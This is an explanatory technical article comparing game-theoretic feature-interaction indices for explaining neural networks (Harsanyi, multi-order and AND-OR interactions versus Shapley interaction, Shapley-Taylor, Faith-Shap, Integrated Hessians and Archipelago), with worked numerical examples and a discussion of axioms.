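# Zhang Quanshi's interaction indices compared with other measures of feature interaction

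## What do these methods measure, and who proposed them?

A feature-interaction index is a formula that assigns a number to the joint effect of a set of inputs on a model's output. Researchers use these indices to explain single predictions of deep neural networks, for instance to find which words in a sentence jointly led a classifier to label it positive. Most of the formulas come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who work in coalitions should divide their earnings. The formulas treat the inputs as players and the model's output as the earnings.

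Zhang Quanshi's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University works with three of these indices. Harsanyi interactions, named after the economist John Harsanyi, measure what a set of inputs adds beyond all its smaller subsets. Multi-order interactions measure the interaction between two inputs while a fixed number of other inputs is present. AND-OR interactions split an output into effects that need every input in a set and effects that need at least one. Among the other measures, the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap extend the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing credit among individual players. Integrated Hessians uses the model's derivatives, and Archipelago searches for groups of interacting inputs and scores each group as a whole.

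### Why scores for single inputs fall short

The older practice, feature attribution, gives each input one score. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, as an example of two words that contribute to the meaning jointly and not independently. An attribution method divides the credit between "green" and "hand". Someone who sees only those two scores cannot tell whether the model has learned the idiom or treats each word as weak evidence on its own.

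The difference can matter for debugging. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, expect a sentiment model to show an interaction between "not" and the word it negates. They argue that the network needs fixing if it shows no such interaction.

### Masking and baseline values

Measuring a joint effect requires the model's output with some inputs missing. Most networks cannot run with inputs missing, so researchers mask an input by replacing it with a baseline value that represents its absence. The masked output v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in the set S keep their values and all others take their baselines. The game-theoretic indices are computed only from these masked outputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ of them, from v(∅), where every input is at baseline, to v(N), the output on the full input.

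The output has to be a single number. For classifiers, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, use the log-odds of the correct class. The number of inputs, n, also has to be small enough to compute all 2ⁿ outputs. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, worked with three-dimensional shapes of about 2,500 points each, so they treated 8 to 10 labelled parts of each shape, such as a motorbike's seat or front wheel, as the inputs. This requires at most 1,024 masked outputs per shape.

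Researchers have not agreed on a baseline. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, want it to convey an "absence of signal", but which values do that depends on the data. Li and Zhang used the dataset mean for tables and photographs, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the whole point cloud for three-dimensional shapes. For text, Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a word vector of zeros or an out-of-vocabulary word. Ren and colleagues call the optimal baseline an open problem and tune the values, starting from the mean and staying close to it, so that the output breaks down into fewer large interactions. An explanation can therefore have few large interactions partly because of the choice of baseline rather than because of the network.

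### The discrete derivative and the Harsanyi interaction

Take two inputs i and j, and a context T, meaning the set of other inputs that keep their values. The discrete derivative of the pair in that context is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, explain the discrete derivative of two inputs, i and j, as what i contributes when j is present minus what i contributes when j is absent. A positive value means that the inputs complement each other, while a negative value points to redundancy, as when either of two synonyms would have been enough. The definition extends to larger sets in the same way, so the discrete derivative of three inputs is the change that the third makes to the interaction of the other two. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic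 and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, caution that a value of zero rules out only a simultaneous interaction of the whole set, and that smaller groups inside it may still interact.

The Harsanyi interaction of a set S is its discrete derivative in the empty context, with every input outside S at baseline. Written out, it is an alternating sum over all subsets T of S:

H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T).

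The Harsanyi interaction of S also equals v(S) minus the Harsanyi interactions of all smaller subsets of S, including the empty set. The remainder is the effect that appears only when all of S is present. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the words "take", "it" and "easy" together push a model towards the meaning "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that effect.

A small model shows how the numbers work. Let the output be

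x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂·x₃,

with all three inputs equal to 1 and all baselines equal to 0. The eight masked outputs and the Harsanyi interactions are:

| Inputs kept, S | Masked output v(S) | Harsanyi interaction H(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 3 |

For the pair {1, 2} the sum is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. For all three inputs it is 6 − 3 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 3. These results match the coefficients of the formula because, as Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens recall in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, any function of on-off inputs can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products like those in the formula, and its coefficients are the Harsanyi interactions. A trained network does not come with such a formula, so its coefficients have to be computed from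 the masked outputs.

The example also shows how much the interactions depend on the baseline. If the baseline of input 3 is 1 instead of 0, masking input 3 has no effect. The three-way interaction then disappears and the interaction of {1, 2} rises from 2 to 5, although the model and its input are the same.

Context has a similar effect. The discrete derivative of {1, 2} is 2 when input 3 is masked and 6 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 5 when input 3 is present, because the three-way term then counts as well. Deng and colleagues call it naive to measure a pair only in the empty context, since the interaction may change depending on which other inputs are present. Measuring a pair that way gives its Harsanyi interaction, which other papers from the same group rely on. The two positions are compatible because a full list of Harsanyi interactions records the influence of context under larger sets, here as the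 3 for {1, 2, 3}.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value gives each individual input a score. The score is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over all orders in which the inputs can be added one at a time. In the example, adding input 3 raises the output by 3 if it comes last and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Input 3 comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1. The Shapley values of inputs 1 and 2 are 3 and 2.

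A quicker way to compute the Shapley value is to divide each Harsanyi interaction equally among the inputs in its set. Input 1 then receives all of its individual effect of 1, half of the pairwise interaction of 2 and a third of the three-way interaction of 3, which again adds up to 3. Ren and colleagues credit this result to Harsanyi and use it to argue that Harsanyi interactions are more elementary than the Shapley value, and that the Shapley value is a way of reallocating them.

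The reallocation loses information. The model 3·x₁ + 2·x₂ + x₃ has no interactions, yet on the same input it also has the output 6 and the Shapley values 3, 2 and 1. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives a more extreme example, a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. Integrated Gradients, a derivative-based attribution method, gives the same scores when both inputs are off as when both are on. The Shapley values are also the same, zero for each input in both cases. The discrete derivative of the pair does distinguish the two cases. If the high output is 1, it is 0 with both inputs off and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 with both on.

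### Four axioms and the room they leave

Researchers usually defend an index by listing axioms, which are properties that any reasonable score should have. Four axioms recur in this literature. Linearity means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Symmetry means that two inputs that are interchangeable in the model get equal scores. Under the dummy axiom, an input that never changes the output scores zero, alone and in every set that contains it. Efficiency means that all reported effects add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is 6 in the running example.

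For single inputs, only the Shapley value satisfies these four axioms, and that uniqueness explains much of its popularity. The axioms don't determine a unique index for interactions, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) describe in *Faith-Shap* as the central difficulty of the field. In the running example, suppose an index may report only single inputs and pairs. The three-way effect of 3 then has to be reassigned to them. One rule divides it equally among the pairs, which gives 1 for {1}, 3 for {1, 2}, and 1 each for {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Another divides it equally among the single inputs, which gives 2 for {1}, 1 each for {2} and {3}, and 2 for {1, 2}. Both lists add up to 6, and both rules, applied consistently to every model, satisfy all four axioms.

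Each rival index closes this gap by adding a requirement. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, added a recursive axiom, which derives a set's score from the scores of smaller sets with one member present and absent. The resulting Shapley interaction index satisfies efficiency only for single inputs, not for the full list of effects. To restore efficiency, Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced the recursive axiom with one that keeps the effects of large sets out of the scores for smaller sets, except for sets of the largest size reported. Tsai and colleagues found both additions less natural than the original four axioms and instead required the scores to approximate v as closely as possible.

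How natural an axiom is remains a matter of judgement, and the objection to the recursive axiom is weaker than it looks. Fujimoto and colleagues had already called that axiom technical and "tailor-made", but they derived the same Shapley interaction index from other axioms that are easier to interpret. They also gave a set of axioms that only the Harsanyi interaction satisfies. Several incompatible indices therefore have uniqueness theorems, so having one is little reason to prefer an index.

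### Chronology and names

Shapley published his value in 1953. Harsanyi introduced his dividends in 1959, according to Dehez (2017), *On Harsanyi dividends and asymmetric values*, although Li and Zhang cite a later paper, Harsanyi (1963), *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*. Owen then defined an interaction index for pairs, which Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered some twenty years later, in 1993. Grabisch extended it to sets of any size in 1997, as Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018) recount in *An interaction index for multichoice games*, and Roubens and Grabisch published their axioms in 1999. Machine learning researchers took up the subject in earnest around 2020. Shapley-Taylor circulated from 2019, and Integrated Hessians and Archipelago both appeared in 2020. Zhang's group introduced its multi-order interactions the same year in a short paper, Zhang,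 Chen and colleagues (2020), *Technical Note*, which already cites Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians. The paper breaks Owen's pairwise index down by context. Ren and colleagues brought Harsanyi interactions to neural networks in 2021, and Faith-Shap came out in 2022.

Game theorists call H(S) the Harsanyi dividend, in combinatorics it is the Möbius transform, and Zhang's group also calls it the AND interaction, because the effect occurs only when every input in the set is present. The group also describes the sets themselves as "concepts" that the network encodes. That claim needs empirical evidence, because H(S) can be computed for any function. Li and Zhang acknowledge that the interactions might be only a mathematical transformation, and they run experiments to test this.

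The word "order" is more confusing because it has two meanings. In most papers it means interaction size, the number of inputs in the interacting set. Dhamdhere and colleagues' "order of explanation" k and Tsai and colleagues' maximum interaction order ℓ both refer to the size of the largest set the index may report. In the multi-order work of Zhang's group, the interacting set is always a pair, and the order m is the context size, the number of other inputs present during the measurement, from 0 to n − 2. If the pair is the two eyes in a picture of a face, m is how much of the rest of the picture is visible. In the running example, the pair {1, 2} has an interaction of order 0 equal to 2 and an interaction of order 1 equal to 5.

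Readers who confuse the two senses can misread Deng and colleagues' report that networks represent low-order and high-order interactions strongly and mid-order ones weakly. Their result concerns pairs measured with about half of the other inputs visible, and does not directly describe interactions among mid-sized sets. The two quantities are related, though, because a pair's interaction measured in a large context also includes the effects of larger sets that contain the pair, as the 5 above includes the three-way effect of 3. The *Technical Note* acknowledges this mixture and proposes a purified version that removes the contributions of smaller contexts.

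## How do the lab's interactions convert into the Shapley-style indices?

The Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are all weighted sums of Harsanyi interactions. They differ in how they share out the effect of a large set among the smaller sets inside it. The conversion rests on a formula that Ren and colleagues prove for the discrete derivative. In a context S, the discrete derivative of a set T equals the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of T joined with every subset of S:

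Δ(T in context S) = Σ H(T ∪ S′), over all S′ ⊆ S.

In the running example, x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂·x₃, the formula splits the discrete derivative of {1, 2} with input 3 present into 2, the effect of {1, 2}, and 3, the effect of {1, 2, 3}. An index that averages discrete derivatives over many contexts weights the effect of a larger set by how often the set's other inputs are all present in those contexts.

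Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) point out in *SHAP-IQ* that every index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy property is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the set and the context. They call such indices cardinal interaction indices. The Harsanyi interaction is one of them, with all its weight on the empty context.

### Three ways to share out a larger effect

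To get the Shapley interaction index of a set T, fuse T into a single input, add all inputs in random order, and take the discrete derivative of T in the context of whatever came before it. The effect H(S ∪ T) counts only if every member of S came before T, which happens with probability 1/(|S| + 1). Hence

Shapley interaction(T) = Σ H(S ∪ T) / (|S| + 1), over all S outside T.

The pair {1, 2} gets 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, and {1, 3} and {2, 3} get 1.5 each. The three-way set stays at 3, and the single inputs get their Shapley values of 3, 2 and 1. The seven scores add up to 15.5, although the output is 6, because the index counts the same effect in sets of several sizes. For example, the three-way effect of 3 adds a total of 3 to the single inputs, 4.5 to the pairs and 3 to the full set.

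Shapley-Taylor avoids this double counting by fixing a maximum size k. A set smaller than k keeps its Harsanyi interaction, and a set T of size k gets

Shapley-Taylor(T) = Σ H(S ∪ T) / C(|S| + k, k), over all S outside T,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The divisor is the number of subsets of size k inside S ∪ T, so each of them receives an equal share of the larger effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive the same rule from random orders: a larger effect goes to whichever k of its members arrive last. With k = 2, the single inputs keep 1, 0 and 0, and the pairs get 3, 1 and 1.

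Faith-Shap also has a maximum size, ℓ, but it passes part of each larger effect to every set inside it, small ones included. The closed form that Tsai and colleagues prove is

Faith-Shap(S) = H(S) + (−1)^(ℓ − |S|) · |S|/(ℓ + |S|) · C(ℓ, |S|) · Σ [C(|T| − 1, ℓ) / C(|T| + ℓ − 1, ℓ + |S|)] · H(T),

where the sum runs over all T that contain S and have more than ℓ members. For ℓ = 2 and an effect of size 3, the formula gives each pair a share of 1/2 and each single input a share of −1/6. The four lists compare as follows.

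| Set | Harsanyi | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {2} | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| {3} | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 3 | none | none |
| Sum | 6 | 15.5 | 6 | 6 |

Faith-Shap gives input 3 a score of −0.5, although adding that input never lowers the output. Faith-Shap scores are regression coefficients, and here the pair scores sum to 0.5 more than the total, so the single-input scores must sum to −0.5. The −0.5 on its own therefore doesn't show that input 3 is harmful.

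Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index give the same pair scores here only because the example has three inputs. If the output is a product of four inputs, each pair gets 1/3 from the Shapley interaction index, 3/10 from Faith-Shap and 1/6 from Shapley-Taylor.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. In their example, three inputs contribute 1 each and their three-way product adds c. They expect each pair to score c/3, as it does under Shapley-Taylor, but the Shapley interaction index gives c/2. One repair is to subtract half of an input's pair scores from its Shapley value, which restores efficiency. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that this leaves 1 − c/3 for each single input, but their formula gives 1 − c/6, so the sign flips at c = 6, not c = 3. In the running example, the repair gives 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the same as Faith-Shap.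 Fumagalli and colleagues describe a version for larger sets, called n-Shapley Values.

The indices differ more on a majority vote among three inputs, where the output is 1 if at least two inputs are present. Each pair has a Harsanyi interaction of 1, and the full set has −2 because the three pairs add up to 3 but the output is only 1. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is therefore 1 − 2/2 = 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this result unexpected because any pair makes a majority. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap, which postdates their paper, also gives each pair 0 and assigns 1/3 to each single input. An analyst who saw only the pair scores of 0 would conclude that the voting rule has no pairwise interactions.

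### Splitting a pair's interaction by context size

The multi-order interaction explains that zero. For a pair of inputs and a context size m, it is the pair's average discrete derivative over all contexts of m other inputs. In the majority vote, it is 1 at m = 0, because two votes complement each other when the third is absent, and −1 at m = 1, because they are redundant when the third is present. These values average to zero. The unweighted mean over all context sizes is always the Shapley interaction index, as Zhang and colleagues show in their work on dropout. For the pair {1, 2} in the running example, the index is the mean of 2 and 5, or 3.5.

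The other indices are also averages over context size, with different weights. Grouping the published formulas by context size gives these weights for a pair among n inputs:

| Index | Weight on context size m | With n = 10: m = 0, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 1 at m = 0, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/(n − 1) | 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 2(n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)) | 0.20, 0.11, 0.02 |
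| Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | 6(m + 1)(n − 1 − m) / ((n − 1)n(n + 1)) | 0.05, 0.15, 0.05 |

Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small contexts and Faith-Shap to medium-sized ones. If two indices disagree about a pair, it may only be because the pair behaves differently in contexts of different sizes. The multi-order values would show whether it does.

The Shapley-Taylor weights also follow from an efficiency property for multi-order interactions, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*. Under this property, the output minus its baseline equals the sum of the individual effects v({i}) − v(∅) plus a weighted sum of all pairs' interactions at all context sizes m. The weighted sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction, with weight (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)). Adding the two directions gives the Shapley-Taylor weight. In the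 running example, the pairs contribute 3, 1 and 1, and input 1 contributes its individual effect of 1.

The lab uses this property to study adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Because the output splits into parts by context size, the damage from an attack does too. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the attack barely changed the interactions in small contexts, but with 95% of the other image regions present, the average interaction fell from 0.01 to −0.059. In networks trained on attacked images, a larger share of the damage came from small and medium contexts. The lab argues that this training teaches a network local features specific to one category, which are hard for an attacker to assemble into the large-scale pattern of another category.

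The finding shows where attacks do damage, but it is weaker evidence that they target complex concepts. By the conversion formula, a pair's interaction in a context of m inputs is a sum of 2^m Harsanyi interactions. In a big context, many small changes in these terms can add up to a large change in the pair's interaction, even if no single large set of inputs matters much.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier applied the split to dropout, a training method that switches off random units of a network. They measured interactions between units in a hidden layer instead of between inputs. Dropout removes part of every context, and the more units a pattern has, the less likely they are to all be kept. They derived from this that dropout weakens interactions, provided that the contributions of most patterns have the same sign. The majority vote does not meet this condition, since its contributions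 are 1 and −2. In their experiments on small photographs, networks trained with dropout did have weaker interactions, and small contexts accounted for most of the interaction strength.

They also connected interactions with overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples. They gave 5% of the training images wrong labels and found stronger interactions on those images than on the rest (0.0117 against 0.0065 for a set of celebrity faces). They also added a penalty on interaction strength to the training objective. When trained on a tenth of a standard image set, AlexNet, an older image classifier, reached 66.2% accuracy without dropout or the penalty, 67.5% with dropout and 70.0% with the best of five penalty weights. The penalty uses the average interaction over all contexts, so its success is better evidence for measuring interactions in general than for splitting them by context.

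### The recursive and interaction distribution axioms

Under the recursive axiom, the score of {1, 2} is the score of input 1 when input 2 is always present minus its score when input 2 is always absent. The same rule gives the scores of triples from those of pairs, and so on for larger sets.

The interaction distribution axiom concerns models with one pure interaction, which output c when every input in a set T is present and 0 otherwise. In Dhamdhere and colleagues' version, a proper subset of T gets a score of zero if it is smaller than the maximum size k. Sets of size k are exempt because their scores must include the effects of larger sets. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that this mixes effects of several sizes in those scores, and that a larger k reduces the mixing but lengthens the explanation. The version from Zhang's group has no maximum size, so T gets c and every other set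 gets zero.

| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency | Recursive | Interaction distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley interaction | yes | single inputs only | yes | no |
| Shapley-Taylor, k below n | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Faith-Shap, ℓ below n | yes | yes | no | no |
| Multi-order, pairs only | yes | with weights and individual effects | does not apply | does not apply |

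In their paper on sparse concepts, Ren and colleagues prove that Harsanyi interactions satisfy all of these axioms and a seventh, anonymity, which says that renaming the inputs doesn't change the interaction values. This makes the first row puzzling, because the uniqueness theorems for two other indices rely on two of the same axioms, the recursive axiom and interaction distribution.

The recursive axiom does not specify the scores of single inputs, and Roubens and Grabisch also require those to be Shapley values. In the running example, the Shapley value of input 1 is 4.5 when input 2 is always present and 1 when it is always absent, so the pair's score is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. If the score of a single input is instead its individual effect, v({i}) − v(∅), the same rule gives 3 − 1 = 2, the Harsanyi interaction. Starting from Banzhaf values, which weight every context equally, gives the Banzhaf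 interaction index. Dhamdhere and colleagues do not state the extra condition separately when they summarize the older theorem, because they word the recursive axiom itself in terms of Shapley values.

The Shapley-Taylor theorem singles out one index for each maximum size k, and that index gives no scores to sets larger than k. Harsanyi interactions cover sets of every size, so they are candidates only when k = n. In that case there are no larger effects to share out, and the Shapley-Taylor index equals the Harsanyi interaction. Faith-Shap also equals it when ℓ = n, because the sum in its closed form is then empty. The seven axioms therefore give no reason to prefer Harsanyi interactions to either index when someone needs scores only for sets up to pairs.

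Tsai and colleagues object that the recursive axiom only secures uniqueness and sacrifices efficiency to do so. They also argue that the interaction distribution axiom assigns too much to sets of the maximum size and too little to smaller sets, which it scores only with no other features present. They illustrate this with a team of 11 people. Each member contributes 1 and every pair loses 0.2 through friction, but one person alone produces nothing. The full team's output is 11 − 0.2 · 55 = 0. With k = 2, Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of 0, although teams of two to ten all have positive outputs. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to construct the example.

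This is a strong case against Shapley-Taylor with a small k, and half of it also applies to Harsanyi interactions. They don't assign the effects of larger groups to groups of a single size, but they do score each person at 0, because a person alone achieves nothing. Their full list is also hard to read here. The rule that one person achieves nothing makes the interaction 1.8 for every pair, −3 for every triple, 4 for every group of four, and so on up to −11 for the whole team. The list therefore has 2,036 nonzero interactions, although the model can be described in three short clauses.

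### AND-OR interactions

Harsanyi interactions describe redundancy clumsily. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two inputs is present. The Harsanyi interactions are 1 for each input and −1 for the pair, so a simple rule takes three terms. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give the example of a film review with the words "boring" and "disappointing", where either word is enough to convey a negative opinion. They add an OR interaction, an effect that appears when at least one member of a set is present. For a nonempty set S it is

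OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N \ T), over all T ⊆ S,

where v(N \ T) is the output with only the inputs in T masked. For the two-input rule, OR({1, 2}) = −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1, and the OR interactions of the single inputs are 0, so one term is enough.

The OR interaction's formula mirrors that of the Harsanyi interaction, with the roles of present and masked inputs exchanged. For a pair, the OR interaction is the discrete derivative in the largest possible context, with its sign reversed. In the running example, the pair {1, 2} has a multi-order value of 2 at m = 0 and 5 at m = 1, so its AND interaction is 2 and its OR interaction is −5. OR interactions alone describe that model less compactly, with seven nonzero terms compared with three for AND interactions.

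Zhang's group therefore combines the two. They split each masked output into two parts,

v_AND(T) = ½·v(T) + γ(T) and v_OR(T) = ½·v(T) − γ(T),

and compute AND interactions from the first part and OR interactions from the second. Since the parts add up to v(T) whatever γ(T) is, every choice of the 2ⁿ numbers γ(T) reproduces all masked outputs exactly. The outputs alone cannot determine the split. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, show this with a function of five on-off inputs that contains the term "x₄ or x₅". One split explains it with three AND interactions and one OR interaction. Another rewrites the term as x₄ + x₅ − x₄·x₅ and uses six AND interactions.

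The group chooses between splits by learning the γ(T) that minimise a sparsity loss, the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR interactions. Li and Zhang also allow small errors in the masked outputs, with a suggested limit of 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅). This shortens the list of interactions further, but they no longer reconstruct the outputs exactly.

Minimizing the sparsity loss does not always pick out a single set of interactions. The model x₁ + x₂ has no interactions, and two individual effects of 1 explain it with a loss of 2. An AND interaction of 1 and an OR interaction of 1 for the pair explain it equally well, with the same loss. Chen and colleagues extracted interactions twice from the same language model, BERT, on the same sentence, starting from different values of γ, and the 100 strongest interactions of the two runs overlapped by only 21%. They attribute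 this to different local minima, but the loss is a sum of absolute values of linear functions of γ, so every local minimum is also a global one. The two runs must have found equally good solutions, as with x₁ + x₂, or stopped before reaching the minimum.

Learning the split also makes the method nonlinear. The sparsest explanation of "x₁ or x₂" is one OR interaction of 1, and those of −x₁ and −x₂ are individual effects of −1. The three models sum to −x₁·x₂, whose sparsest explanation is a single AND interaction of −1, not the sum of the three explanations. So not all the axioms that Ren and colleagues proved for Harsanyi interactions hold for the learned AND-OR version. Chen and colleagues address the ambiguity by extracting interactions from several networks trained for the same task and favouring those that the networks share.

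## How do Integrated Hessians and Archipelago differ from the lab's interactions?

The indices compared so far all use masked outputs. Integrated Hessians instead uses the model's derivatives at points between the baseline and the input. Archipelago uses masked outputs, but scores the total effect of a group, including its members' individual effects.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Gradients moves all inputs together in a straight line from their baselines x′ to their actual values x. The score of an input adds up the output's derivative with respect to that input along the way:

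φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α from 0 to 1.

This score is a differentiable function of the inputs, so Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to it again. The result, φⱼ(φᵢ(x)), measures how much input j contributes to the importance of input i.

In the running example, x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂·x₃, the first application divides each product equally among its factors. Input 1 gets x₁ + x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₂·x₃, which equals 3 at the input. The second application divides these terms in the same way. Input 2 receives half of the second term and a third of the last, 5/6 in total. Input 3 receives 1/3, and input 1 keeps 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6.

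The general formula for two different inputs is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) · ∬ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

For inputs 1 and 2, the second derivative is 2 + 3·x₃, and the integral of αβ(2 + 3αβ) is 2/4 + 3/9 = 5/6, as before. The other two pairs get 1/3 each. The self-interaction term Γᵢᵢ adds an integral of the first derivative to an integral of the same form. These terms are 11/6, 5/6 and 1/3 for inputs 1, 2 and 3, which sum to 3. Each pair counts twice, once in each direction, so the pairs also sum to 3 and the total is 6.

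Integrated Hessians splits a product of m inputs into m² equal parts, one for each ordered pair of different inputs and one for each input with itself, called a self-term. The three-way effect of 3 becomes nine parts of 1/3, with six going to pairs and three to self-terms. Even a pure pairwise effect loses half its value to self-terms. Janizek and colleagues interpret a self-term as an input's main effect after subtracting its interactions, but input 3 has a self-term of 1/3 although it never changes the output on its own and the Harsanyi interaction of input 3 alone is 0.

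Integrated Hessians scores also depend on what the model does between baseline and input. With inputs of 1 and baselines of 0, x₁·x₂ and x₁⁹·x₂ give the same output under each of the four maskings, so the pair's Harsanyi interaction is 1 in both. Integrated Hessians gives the pair 1/4 in the first model and 9/100 in the second. This sensitivity is useful if gradual changes in an input matter, but it is a distraction if only the input's presence matters.

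Janizek and colleagues prove that their scores satisfy efficiency, which they call interaction completeness. They also prove self-completeness, which means that the self-term of an input without interactions equals its Integrated Gradients score, and versions of linearity, symmetry, sensitivity and implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same scores). The Shapley interaction index satisfies the recursive axiom instead of completeness, and Janizek and colleagues regard the choice between these two axioms as subjective.

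Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, and the formula gives zero for every interaction. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)), a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as β grows. This does not require retraining the network.

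Harsanyi interactions are computed from masked outputs, so they don't require smoothing the network. The model ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the pair's Harsanyi interaction is 1. After smoothing with a large β, Integrated Hessians assigns about 0.17 to the pair in each direction and the remaining 0.65 to the self-terms. A smaller β makes the integral easier to approximate but moves the network further from the original. Smoothing also weakens implementation invariance, because applying ReLU twice is the same as applying it once, but this is not true of SoftPlus.

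Integrated Hessians is faster than its rivals when there are many inputs, but slower when there are few. For a network with 500 inputs, Janizek and colleagues estimate that even a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would need 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 examples. They also tested accuracy on artificial data by removing the top-ranked interactions and retraining the network. They report in the text that Integrated Hessians beat every rival on all five types of interaction, but a figure caption lists the sampled Shapley interaction index as an exception.

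### Archipelago's scores

Janizek and colleagues found that several negative adjectives describing the same noun interact positively in a sentiment classifier. They explain this as saturation: each further adjective adds less to an already negative verdict. Tsang and colleagues object that such a score is uninterpretable as an attribution, because "bad" and "awful" together make a review more negative and readers expect a negative number. They split the task in two. ArchDetect finds the inputs that interact, and ArchAttribute scores each resulting group I by

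ArchAttribute(I) = v(I) − v(∅).

Since the Harsanyi interactions inside a set add up to its masked output, this score is the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of all nonempty subsets of I. The pair {1, 2} gets 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, whereas its Harsanyi interaction is 2.

| Set | Harsanyi | Integrated Hessians | ArchAttribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 11/6 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
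| {1, 2} | 2 | 5/6, twice | 3 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 1/3, twice | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1/3, twice | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | none | 6 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 11 |

The ArchAttribute column adds up to 11 because effects shared by overlapping sets are counted more than once. Archipelago avoids this by scoring only groups that do not overlap.

### How ArchDetect forms the groups

ArchDetect measures each pair's discrete derivative twice, once with all other inputs at baseline and once with all of them present, and averages the squares. Zhang's group uses the first measurement as the pair's AND interaction and the second, with the sign reversed, as its OR interaction. For {1, 2} ArchDetect's result is (2² + 5²)/2 = 14.5, and for each of the other two pairs it is (0² + 3²)/2 = 4.5. Squaring keeps positive and negative derivatives from canceling, so in the majority vote among three inputs ArchDetect gives every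 pair 1, while the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0.

ArchDetect then merges pairs that share an input. In the running example, all three pairs interact, so they form a single group with a score of 6. In practice, Tsang and colleagues keep only the strongest pairs, three for text and five for X-rays. Keeping only the strongest pair here would give the groups {1, 2} with a score of 3 and {3} with a score of 0, which together account for only half of the output.

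ArchDetect uses two contexts, which keeps the number of model calls proportional to the square of the number of inputs, but it can miss interactions that need some inputs present and others absent. In the model x₁·x₂·x₃·(1 − x₄)·(1 − x₅), it links inputs 4 and 5 but does not connect them to the other three. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures rarely matter. Adding a third, random context changed the list of top pairs relatively little for a text classifier and an image classifier, which supports the assumption for those models.

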